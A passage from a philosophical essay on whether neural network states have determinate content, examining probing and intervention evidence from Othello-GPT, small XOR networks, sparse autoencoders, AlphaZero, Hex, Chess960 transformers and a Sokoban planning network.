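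The dispute between *green* and *target* is different, because a green cube marked as a distractor is green but is not a target. If the robot approaches this cube, a defender of *target* can still say that it has made a mistake. That defence is less plausible if the robot still approaches after seeing the cube from every side in good light, but this would not show that a mistake is impossible. Someone could likewise insist that the network in CoinRun represents its goal as the coin and is wrong about where the coin is, but this is hard to maintain when a coin in plain view makes no detectable difference to the reward the network predicts.

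## Do measurements inside the network single out one content or one state?

If the robot approaches a green cube and drives past a red ball, we learn which feature it follows, but not whether *s* or some other part of the network is responsible. Researchers can learn more by measuring *s* itself, but they then need to decide which measurements would show that a state represents one property and not another.

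### Three conditions and their tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

1. the activations carry information about the property;
2. the network uses this information to perform its task;
3. the activations can misrepresent the property, at least in principle.

Harding took these conditions from existing philosophical theories, and she intends them to suit followers of both Neander and Millikan. Her own contribution was to match each condition with a measurement.

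A probe tests the first condition. Suppose that half the objects the robot sees are green. Before anyone looks at the activations, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether an object is green, as with the toss of a coin. If a probe's average error on new objects (its cross-entropy, also in bits) is 0.1, then knowing the activations leaves at most 0.1 bits of uncertainty. Where *Z* is the property and *h* is the activations, the information that *h* carries about *Z* is

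I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*) ≥ 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 bits

A probe sets only a lower limit. If it fails, a different probe might still succeed.

Chalmers mentions an objection to probes, that correlations are easy to find. Harding's second condition addresses this objection. To test whether a network meets the condition, researchers edit the activations to make the property harder to read, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the network performs its task worse.

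Removing one piece of information from a network without changing anything else is difficult. In Harding's example, the language model BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children … at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". When researchers remove the information about which nouns are singular, BERT no longer prefers either verb. This suggests that BERT was using that information, unless the edit also scrambled its information about the structure of the sentence, which could explain the result instead.

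Another difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read the information. Harding suggests training many probes, each simple enough that the later layers could do a similar calculation, and accepting an edit only if it makes all their predictions less certain. She regards exactly which probes qualify as an open problem.

Researchers test the third condition by correcting a supposed error. Harding imagines that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone explains this by saying that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researchers edit the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the explanation passes the test.

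*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to the first two but drops the third. Harding included the third because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. The paper objects that a mostly inaccurate representation can also lead to success, as when the prey animal flees from every rustle. This is a fair point about explanation, but the disjunction problem returns without some possibility of error.

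All these tests are approximate in practice. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, find that the more thoroughly an edit changes the intended property, the more it tends to disturb other properties. Harding accepts that representation will therefore be a matter of degree.

In the robot's training items, *green* and *ball-shaped* always go together, so no edit could remove information about one and keep information about the other. Harding says that when researchers cannot separate two correlated properties, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which one the activations represent. That conclusion seems premature if the test items can include green cubes and red balls. A probe for green might then succeed where a probe for balls fails, which would mean that researchers had simply not known which property the activations represented.

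The third test also fails to decide between *green* and *target* when the robot approaches a green cube marked as a distractor. The robot does better at its task if researchers edit *s* so that it no longer indicates a target, so *s* passes the test as misrepresenting the cube as a target. But if *s* means *green*, there is no error to correct, because the cube is green. Both results are what Millikan, who favors *target*, and Neander, who favors *green*, would expect.

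### Black and white, mine and theirs

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied tests much like Harding's first two to a network that doesn't use natural language. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves. They gave it each move as one of 60 symbols, without the rules or any indication that there was a board. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorized games cannot explain this accuracy, because another copy, trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, was wrong only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

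Li and colleagues then tried to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong about more than 20% of squares in every layer. On an untrained network they were wrong about at least 26.7%, so training had apparently made little difference. A non-linear probe, which is a small neural network, had an error rate of only 1.7% in the best layer. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 25% on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe was not simply computing the board from the activations.

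Li and colleagues next edited the activations until the probe's output showed that one tile had changed colour. If the network uses this information, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. They counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The edit reduced these mistakes from 2.68 to 0.12 per position. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, where mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06. They concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially non-linear way.

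A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Their labels marked whether each tile belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs").

| Labels | Kind of probe | Best accuracy in any layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, white or empty | linear | 75.0% |
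| Black, white or empty | non-linear | 98.7% |
| Mine, theirs or empty | linear | 99.6% |

For comparison, always guessing the most common state of that square at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

A little algebra explains why the choice of labels matters so much. Let *m* be 1 for my tile and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The tile is black when *m* and *t* are equal, so its colour is the product *m* × *t*. A linear probe that has only *m* and *t* to work with can compute *am* + *bt* + *k* for some fixed *a*, *b* and *k*, and to read colour it has to give a positive number for black and a negative one for white:

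- For the two black cases, *a* + *b* + *k* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0. Adding them gives *k* > 0.
- For the two white cases, *a* − *b* + *k* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *k* < 0. Adding them gives *k* < 0.

No value of *k* satisfies both. So if a network encodes owner and turn linearly, a linear probe for colour will fail even though the activations determine every tile's colour.

### Two contents or one described twice

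For a single tile, *black* and *mine* are different contents. They agree whenever Black is to move and disagree whenever White is. By contrast, "e4 is occupied" and "d4 is the mirror image of an occupied square" are true in exactly the same positions.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out every tile's colour from who owns it, and who owns it from its colour. If a proposition is the set of situations in which it is true, then a complete description of the position expresses the same proposition whether it uses colours or owners. The claim that the network represents the board and whose turn it is therefore means the same in either vocabulary, but the claim that a particular direction represents a black tile on e4 changes if it is restated in terms of owners.

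Li and colleagues' edits could not show which vocabulary fits the network better, because at any moment turning a black tile white is the same as giving it to the other player. Nanda and colleagues added a vector for "mine" to the activations, regardless of whose turn it was, and mistakes fell from 2.72 per position to 0.10. For this to work, the same vector has to make a tile black on Black's turns and white on White's, which fits *mine* and not *black*. They also looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier moves, and found some that attended only to one player's moves and switched players at every turn.

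In hindsight, we should expect this result, because the legal moves stay the same if every tile changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. Colour therefore isn't needed to predict legal moves. But a probe with 98.7% accuracy and a successful intervention had both seemed to support *black*, and the better candidate was found only because someone tested it. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Their result doesn't exclude a third set of labels that fits even better.

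The same study contains a case that further measurement may not resolve. Othello tiles never leave the board, so apart from the four central squares, which start full, a square is empty exactly when nobody has played there. Nanda and colleagues traced how the network computes which squares are empty and found that when a player moves, attention heads in the first layer write a vector that points almost directly away from the "empty" direction (the average cosine similarity is −0.862, where −1 is exactly opposite). They conclude that the direction encodes "not played".

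A record of past moves produces this state, which suggests that on Neander's view it represents *not yet played*. The state is useful because players can only move to empty squares, which suggests that for Millikan it represents *empty*. This repeats the dispute about the frog, except that the frog can meet a lead pellet, while no legal game of Othello contains an empty square where somebody has played. Nanda and colleagues also "erased" tiles by pushing the activations along this direction, and mistakes fell from 2.73 to 0.02. That result fits both contents, since the network would treat the square as available either way.

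They end with an invented case in which the difference really may be one of description. Suppose a network calculates the gravitational force between two objects, and the value of one of its neurons equals the square of the distance between them. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. "The distance is 3" and "the squared distance is 9" are true in the same situations, so the choice resembles Davidson's choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

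The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" also worked in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), but Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuned networks relied more on the legal moves than on the full board. These findings are compatible because Harding's second condition is about whether a network uses information for a particular task.

### The same board in several places

Neither Othello study found the board in a single internal state. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a tile in one layer and the next layer changed it back. They had to repeat the edit over several layers before the network's predictions matched the edited board. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. They suggest that later layers may still be using information from earlier ones, or that the network may repair its own calculations.

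They found that another direction marks the tiles that changed hands on the latest move. When they subtracted this direction for one of these tiles, the network largely predicted the moves that would be legal if the tile had not changed hands, and mistakes fell from 1.69 to 0.49. So two directions can change which player the network treats as a tile's owner.

The network may also have more than one way to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. Few squares are empty by then, and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut based on empty squares might be enough. Yet editing the network's internal board late in the game still works, reducing mistakes from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network uses both the shortcut and the board, through several circuits (sets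 of units and connections that carry out a task).

### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

Othello-GPT is too large for anyone to list all its circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each, computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A tile's colour in Othello depends in much the same way on whose turn it is and who owns the tile.

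Méloux and colleagues tried two common ways of explaining a network. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They deleted everything outside each possible circuit and checked whether what remained still gave the right answers. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each unit in these circuits with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, for a total of about 45,500.

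The second way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They tested two algorithms for exclusive or:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The test swaps activations between inputs. In the first algorithm, when both inputs are 1, "A or B" is true and "not (A and B)" is false, so the output is 0. When both inputs are 0, "not (A and B)" is true. If a group of units carries the value of "not (A and B)", then copying its activations from the second case into the first should change the output from 0 to 1. Méloux and colleagues call a mapping from an algorithm's steps to groups of units perfect if every such swap has the predicted result. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

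The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the numbers but did not remove the ambiguity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed the test.

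These figures overstate how much the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network can run one algorithm in two places. The first test also shows only that a circuit could do the job alone, not that the network uses it.

Some of the ambiguity in the labels may come from treating a unit as either on or off. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when neither input is 1, 0.5 when one is, and 0.9 when both are. If we count anything above 0.3 as "on", the unit computes OR, and if we count only values above 0.7, it computes AND. It may be more natural to say that the unit registers how many inputs are 1. The two labels would then be coarse versions of one finer content. This would not help us choose between the two algorithms for XOR if both pass every test on the same units.

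### Mappings and features that depend on the researcher

Méloux and colleagues used fairly simple mappings between algorithms and units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly general assumptions, researchers can map any algorithm onto any network if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, such mappings passed every swap test on randomly initialised language models, which could not do the task. This happens because the activations still contain most of the information in the input, so a sufficiently powerful mapping can perform the algorithm itself. A non-linear probe carries a milder risk of computing what it is meant to detect.

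Many researchers hope to treat the rarely active units of sparse autoencoders, or "features", as a language model's concepts. But Williams and colleagues point out that the number of features and how fine-grained they are depend on the settings researchers choose, and that researchers have no principled reason to prefer one set of features over another.

In the 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the features of another. It split a feature for Einstein into features for *scientist*, *Germany* and *famous person*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also from 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared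 only about 30% of their features.

Features that appear in only one run may not be artefacts. If a network has far more usable directions than an autoencoder has units, each run might find a different sample of them. But someone who has run the method only once cannot say that the resulting list contains *the* concepts of the network.

### Narrowing the choice or accepting it

The most direct reply is to restrict the mappings. If only linear ones count, a probe can do little computation of its own, and in Othello the restriction favours *mine* over *black*. Researchers also have an independent reason for this restriction. Units in a later layer first add up weighted activations, so they can easily read anything encoded along a direction. But those units then apply a non-linear step, and two layers together can read things that a linear probe misses. The right limit on the mapping therefore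 depends on what the rest of the network can compute, which is the problem Harding leaves open.

Another suggestion is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask why we should dismiss a completely different algorithm merely because it needs one more unit. They are more hopeful about requiring an explanation to pass several tests. For example, it might have to account for every state of the network and show that the parts it leaves out make no difference. This would count against a circuit that could perform the task alone but normally shares it with others. Several explanations might still pass, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to narrow them down to one.

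Researchers could instead accept many explanations of the same network. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, that use different terms but make the same predictions. Williams and colleagues argue that no single way of dividing a network into parts must be the true one. Biologists describe both a neuron firing and the channels opening in its membrane without asking which is the real mechanism. On this view, the Einstein feature and its three components can both be useful, depending on what a researcher wants to explain.

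This is convincing for descriptions at different levels of detail, but less so when two explanations conflict about which information the network uses. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute over whether some interventions work by activating normally dormant pathways. Defenders of one method replied that their explanations still let researchers predict and control the network. That is a good answer for someone who wants to steer a network, but a researcher who says the network uses a concept is claiming something about what happens when nobody intervenes.

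### What counts as the same vehicle

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with brains. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace addresses philosophers who think that content depends partly on what we want to explain, but that its vehicles, the brain patterns that carry it, are real. They argue that scientists can find the same pattern again at other times, in other brains and with other instruments. Mace replies that nobody has said what makes two patterns the same.

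In one of her examples, researchers genetically modify animals so that active neurons glow green, then look for the group that glows when an animal remembers something. A similar group glows the next day. It might count as the same vehicle because its neurons are in the same places, have the same connections, or send signals to the same regions. Requiring an exact match on all of these would be too strict, since connections change from moment to moment. For a single neuron, the vehicle could be each electrical pulse, a sequence of pulses, or their average rate.

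In practice, neuroscientists ignore some detail by averaging over many neurons or smoothing out the timing of pulses, much as we treat "cat" and "CAT" as the same word. Mace thinks this is reasonable as research, but it could lump together patterns that the brain keeps apart or remove a detail that matters to how the brain works. She concludes that finding a pattern again after this averaging or smoothing doesn't establish that the brain uses it.

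Some of these problems are milder for artificial networks. Researchers can record every activation, and the weights stay fixed after training, so a direction they find will still be there later. But better instruments would not have helped Méloux and colleagues, who already knew everything about their network and still found 85 circuits. They lacked a criterion for choosing among the circuits, or perhaps no single circuit was the correct one.

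The comparison with brains becomes closer when researchers study several networks, because networks that start from different random values have no units in common and researchers have to match their states by what those states do. Shea suggested in 2007 that vehicles of the same type should occur in different networks trained on the same task, and should help explain why the networks succeed on new examples. But researchers often match states using the same labels, for instance by training a "mine" probe on each network. They have then used a content to identify the vehicle, so they cannot treat the vehicle as independent evidence for that content.

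### Which positions need a unique vehicle

Someone who thinks *s* has one exact content can accept that other states have it too. If an animal has two hearts, each has the function of pumping blood. But if many circuits could do the same job, a teleosemantic theorist would have to use the training history to show which parts made the difference.

Freiesleben's definition also allows several vehicles, but its test of removing or manipulating a part can fail when one state can substitute for another. If either of two states is enough for the network's predictions, switching off one may leave the predictions unchanged. Researchers who switch off each state separately could therefore conclude that neither represents the concept. Treating both states together as the relevant part solves this problem, but researchers have to suspect that there is a backup before they can test for it.

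An interpretivist who relies only on behaviour can attribute a content to a network without finding a single internal state that carries it. Dennett's chess program, for example, could be said to think it should "get the queen out early", though no single state in it meant that. An interpretivist who, like Lewis, also considers internal workings may find that two algorithms fit the network equally well. If so, there is no fact about which algorithm the network follows, but it is still a fact that the network computes exclusive or.

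The supervaluationist can most easily accept many vehicles, because a Ramsey sentence requires only that some state plays the specified role. A claim about location can also be determinately true if it holds for every admissible choice of vehicle. If all 85 circuits included a certain unit, "the calculation passes through this unit" would be determinately true. If only 40 did, the claim would be indeterminate unless we specified which circuit it was about.

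These results give little support to a sceptic who doubts whether a state without connections to language has a content that our words could express. Finding a single, sharply located state would not remove this doubt, and finding several would not strengthen it.

The results matter most to anyone who thinks a network has concepts without human names. If two autoencoders both find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers can match the features by their label. For an unnamed concept, they have only the direction and the examples it picks out. Schut and colleagues used directions in AlphaZero to choose chess positions that might teach people a new concept. If another search of the same network produced different directions, researchers could not tell from the directions alone whether they had found different concepts or the same ones in another form. They would have to compare the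 positions each direction selects and check whether someone who learned from one set could solve puzzles from the other.

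## Does a coarse attribution predict anything in a system without language?

A coarse label may help researchers predict what a network will do, but it is worth having only if it leads to better predictions than a record of the network's past behaviour alone. Anyone who has watched the ball-seeking robot approach a hundred green balls will expect it to approach the next one, whether or not they think it has a concept of its target.

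A meaningful attribution should therefore meet four requirements:

1. It rules out some behaviour. If every response the robot could make would fit the label, the label predicts nothing.
2. It holds in situations unlike training, where a record of past behaviour is least useful.
3. It predicts better than rival labels, including much cruder ones.
4. If the evidence comes from a probe, the probe does better than control probes trained on random labels, on an untrained network and on the raw inputs.

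### Forty new scenes

Suppose researchers show the robot 40 new scenes. Each contains a green ball or a red cube, as in training, but in an unfamiliar size and lighting. The label implies that the robot will approach the balls and avoid the cubes, and it does so in 37 scenes. Someone who relies on the label, but allows for occasional mistakes, gives each expected response a probability of 0.95, while someone who is only guessing gives it 0.5.

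A response that fits the label is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 times as probable on the label as on a guess. A response that does not fit is only 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 times as probable. Logarithms to base 2 turn these ratios into bits, which we can add up if the scenes are independent:

37 × log₂ 1.9 + 3 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 34.3 − 10.0 = 24.3 bits

The results are therefore about 2^24.3, or 20 million, times as probable given the label as by chance. If only 31 of the 40 responses had fitted, the total would have been −1.2 bits, slightly favouring guessing. Although 31 is well above half, the label predicts 95% accuracy, or about 38 fitting responses.

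However, chance is a very weak baseline. A program that finds the training picture most similar to each new one, and predicts that the robot will do what it did then, would also do far better than chance. If this program also gave its predictions a probability of 0.95, and they matched the label's in all 40 scenes, the evidence would not favour the label over the program, even though both would beat chance by 24.3 bits.

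A scene helps decide between the label and the program only if they make different predictions about it, and each such scene adds log₂(0.95/0.05) ≈ 4.2 bits of evidence for whichever is right. A green ball in dim light might be such a scene, if its picture looks more like a recorded picture of a red cube. If the two disagree about six scenes and the label is right about five of them, the evidence favors the label by (5 − 1) × 4.2 ≈ 17 bits. Researchers can therefore learn more from six well-chosen scenes than from hundreds that resemble the training pictures.

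None of the 40 scenes helps to choose between the four candidate contents, which disagree only about green cubes and red balls. Suppose that the robot then sees ten green cubes and ten red balls, and approaches nine of the cubes and one of the balls. *Green* predicts correctly 18 times out of 20, which adds another 10.0 bits over chance to its score. Its score is then 68 bits higher than that of *ball-shaped*, which makes the opposite prediction every time, and 34 bits higher than that of each of the other two candidates.

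The coarse label also makes a prediction here, though a weaker one. If *s* represents one of the four properties, the robot should treat most green cubes alike and most red balls alike. A forecaster who gives the four candidates equal weight scores about 8 bits above chance on these 20 scenes. That is two bits less than *green* scores, because the forecaster doesn't know in advance which of the four is right. If the robot had instead approached five of the cubes and five of the balls, every candidate would have been wrong half the time, and the coarse label would have scored 24 bits below chance. One green cube cannot refute the coarse label, but a run of inconsistent responses counts heavily against it.

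### Controls for probes

A probe's score can be high for reasons that have nothing to do with what the network has learned:

| Control | What a high score on the control would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| Random labels | The probe can fit labels that mean nothing |
| Untrained network | The network's structure makes the property readable without any training |
| Raw inputs | The property was already easy to read |

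The last two controls matter because a network cannot add information about its input. McGrath and colleagues compare this with encrypting a photograph, which preserves the information but hides the picture. A network's layers can do the reverse and make information easier to extract. Researchers should therefore check whether a probe can extract a property more easily from the trained network than from both the input and the same network before training.

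McGrath and colleagues gave each chess position a random number and trained probes to predict it. No probe can predict such numbers for positions it has not seen, so this control can detect a mistake such as using the same positions for training and testing, but not whether a probe is powerful enough to compute a real concept itself. Detecting that requires labels that follow a rule the probe could learn.

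### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The design of the 2021 AlphaZero study shows what a probe can contribute to a coarse attribution. McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games and removed duplicates. They trained probes on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others. The labels included Stockfish's scores and 116 other concepts, such as whether a player has a fork or a pin. The researchers probed every layer at many stages of training, starting with the untrained network. They got very similar results when they repeated the analysis on a second training run.

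Early in training, the probes could recover very little of Stockfish's overall score for a position. Their accuracy began to climb after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From step 64,000 on, the probes at the tenth layer scored above 0.75, where 1 is perfect. The test positions and the probe training method stayed the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from changes in the network.

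Probes could read the number of pieces on each side almost perfectly from every layer at every stage, but they could also read it from the raw input. A high score for this concept therefore isn't evidence of what AlphaZero learned, which is why the control on raw inputs is necessary.

Probes did badly on some concepts throughout training, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. This is weak evidence that the network lacked such a concept, because McGrath and colleagues restricted the probes to a small share of the activations. Information about pawns may be spread over many activations, since there are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece.

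They also used human concepts to predict the network's estimate of who would win. Early in training, the estimate depended mainly on the number and value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important predictors only relatively late. This fits Kramnik's remark about king safety, though only loosely, because neither he nor the researchers showed that one exact measure of it was responsible.

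McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's estimate differed most from Stockfish's score. In 12 of them, the estimate was more favourable to White, and in all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish can leave such captures out of its score because its search examines them separately, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for some of them itself. "Stockfish's score" was therefore a useful label but not quite the right one, and a label that included immediate threats to the queen would probably have been more accurate.

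### Bridges and dead cells in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues tested each concept both with probes and in play, because a network may not use the information that a probe finds. They studied an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells on a board. Black tries to build an unbroken chain from top to bottom, and White from left to right.

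The simplest of their nine concepts is the bridge. Two of a player's pieces form a bridge if two empty cells lie between them and either cell would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other, so the opponent cannot break the connection. A dead cell cannot affect the result, whoever fills it, so playing there wastes a move.

For the probes, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each concept. The boards without the concept had the same number of pieces, but the pieces that would have formed the pattern were scattered. As a control, they followed a procedure that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 for language models. Lovering and colleagues chose a random new place for every cell and rearranged all the boards the same way. The rearranged boards contained the same information, but their patterns no longer meant anything in Hex.

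They then trained new probes on the network's activations for the rearranged boards and subtracted the new probes' accuracy from that of the original probes. If an original probe scored 95% and the new one 70%, only the 25-point difference would count in favour of the network. The original probes easily detected two patterns that occur along the edge of the board, but the new probes did nearly as well on the rearranged boards, perhaps because these patterns can occur in so few places.

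To test the program's play, the researchers built 100 boards for each concept, arranged so that the program would win if it made the replies the concept requires and lose otherwise. By the end of training, it could use the bridge and all the other connecting patterns to win. It did less well with dead cells, which it still filled in 25% of the tests. The probes for dead cells were also less accurate than those for most other concepts.

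The program began to pass the tests of play before the probes began to improve. Lovering and colleagues think that the program's search, which explores possible continuations, discovered the patterns first, and that the network later learned to imitate the search. If so, the program was using bridges before anyone could find much trace of them in the network. Someone who makes a coarse attribution should therefore say whether it is about the network or the whole program.

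Lovering and colleagues note that another label could also fit their results. In every test with a connecting pattern, the opponent was about to complete a winning chain, so a program could pass by blocking the chain without recognising any particular pattern. They argue against this label because the program's results differed somewhat between patterns, which would be odd if it had used a single trick, but they concede that the differences were small. A board on which the program had to choose between blocking a chain and completing a bridge would distinguish the two labels, much as a green cube distinguishes *green* from *ball-shaped*.

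They also did not test whether the program misplays a bridge on the boards where its network fails to register one. Passing both kinds of test makes it more likely that the information guides the play, but does not prove it.

### Chess from shuffled starting positions

In Chess960, the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, the same for both sides. Players can no longer rely on memorised openings, but they can still use general ideas because the pawns start in their usual places and the aim of the game is the same. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used this variant to test a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead.

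The researchers chose six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, where a pawn protects a knight deep in the opponent's half. They took standard positions from an existing collection, and experts labelled 240 positions from strong Chess960 games, 40 for each concept. The researchers then trained three kinds of probe on four of the network's 18 layers. The most accurate was a linear probe that used as few activations as possible:

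| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
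| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

Lomasov and colleagues report that accuracy drops by 10–20% when probes trained on standard chess are tested on Chess960, and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and does not understand the concepts. But their own figures show smaller drops, ranging from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the six concepts and three kinds of probe, and only four of the 18 exceed ten points.

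The last column of the table also casts doubt on their conclusion. If the network represented these concepts differently in Chess960, probes trained on Chess960 positions should have done better there than probes trained on standard chess. The Chess960 probes averaged 72.0%, compared with 73.9% for the standard ones. One possible reason is that 40 positions per concept are too few to train a good probe. Lomasov and colleagues suggest another, that the concepts are harder to recognise in these positions. But they might be harder for any classifier, or only for this network. A probe on the raw board would help to decide, because if its accuracy fell by as much, the network's memory would not explain the drop. The study reports no such control, and none with random labels or an untrained network.

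A raw-input control would also have helped to interpret how accuracy changed across layers. Accuracy was highest in the early layers, often 80–85% for the sparse probe, and typically fell to 50–65% by the fifteenth. Lomasov and colleagues infer that the later layers think in an increasingly alien way. But they took the activations for their linear probes from the point where the network assesses its chosen move, which it receives as part of its input. In a position that illustrates the advance of the a, b and c pawns, the best move will often be to advance one of them. A probe could then detect the "concept" in an early layer simply because that layer still carries the move.

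Even if the early layers represent the concepts, the later decline has more ordinary explanations. McGrath and colleagues found that probes for threats and for the balance of pieces did worse in AlphaZero's later layers. They suggested that the network had used the information and discarded it, or had encoded it in a way that a linear probe cannot detect. In Hex, probes found long-term concepts most easily in the middle layers, and concepts that decide the game immediately in the last layers. All six concepts in the Chess960 study are long-term, so the same pattern could explain their decline.

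Coarse attributions do better in tests of play. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained another chess transformer of the same size to imitate Stockfish's choice of moves. Nothing forced it to choose legal moves, yet 99.36% of its moves in games of Chess960 were legal, compared with 99.92% in standard chess. On artificial boards with as many as 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2.0% matched Stockfish's preferred move. On those boards, "knows how the pieces move" still predicted its behaviour quite well, although "plays good chess" did not.

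The first-move test in Chess960 is weaker evidence than the tests on whole games and on boards full of knights. The network's first moves were legal 96.45% of the time, but a program that always moved the e-pawn two squares would score 100%, because pawns start on their usual squares in Chess960. No single memorised move would work in the other two tests.

The network's strength at Chess960 depended on its opponents. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six at standard chess but fifth at Chess960. Against people and programs on the website Lichess, its ratings for the two games were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also miss their memorised openings, whereas Stockfish searches in the same way whatever the starting position. So a researcher who says that the network's strategic ideas "survive" in Chess960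 needs to say which opponents she is comparing it with.

### Plans in a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that plays Sokoban well plans ahead. The network's designers had not given it a planning procedure or a model of the maze. The researchers defined planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on the result. This definition leaves open which procedure the network follows, so "it plans" is a coarse attribution.

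They first looked for two properties of each square on the grid: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both depend on what the player does later, so a probe that reads them from the network has to predict the player's behaviour. The smallest probes had only 160 weights and used the activations for one square at a time. They did much better than probes on the raw picture of the maze, even when those were also given the neighbouring squares.

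Bush and colleagues then used the vectors their probes had found to change the network's route. They built 200 mazes in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route. In another 200, it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short route. The researchers shifted its activations towards "never" on the squares of the short route and towards the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

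When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long path in 98.8% of mazes, compared with 27.8% for the random directions. It pushed the box along the long route in 80.6%, compared with 4.1%. The control results for the player's path varied greatly between sets of random directions, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short path can make the network avoid it. The box results were closer in the first layer, at 56.2% and 31.5%.

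The most telling test used a new kind of maze. One box and target are next to each other at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target looks sensible but permanently blocks the corridor. If the network plans by searching through possible routes, it should need more time to detect this problem when the corridor is longer. The researchers gave it extra time by making the player stand still at the start. The network solved at least half of the mazes with the shortest corridors, two squares long, without extra time, but it needed three extra steps to do the same with 14-square corridors.

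The network's past moves would not lead anyone to expect this pattern. A rival label such as "follows good rules of thumb" might be consistent with it, but does not predict it. The probes also showed the planned route growing backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the network changed its first move when the route reached the entrance.

The label "plan" leaves open whether a state represents that the player *will* step onto a square from the left, which is a forecast, or that it *should*, which is closer to an instruction. The probe results fit both readings because the network usually does what it plans. Changing the state changes what the player does, which seems to support the instruction reading, but people also act on forecasts of their own behaviour. The researchers did not need to choose between the two readings to predict the effect of a longer corridor.

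### What a failed test shows

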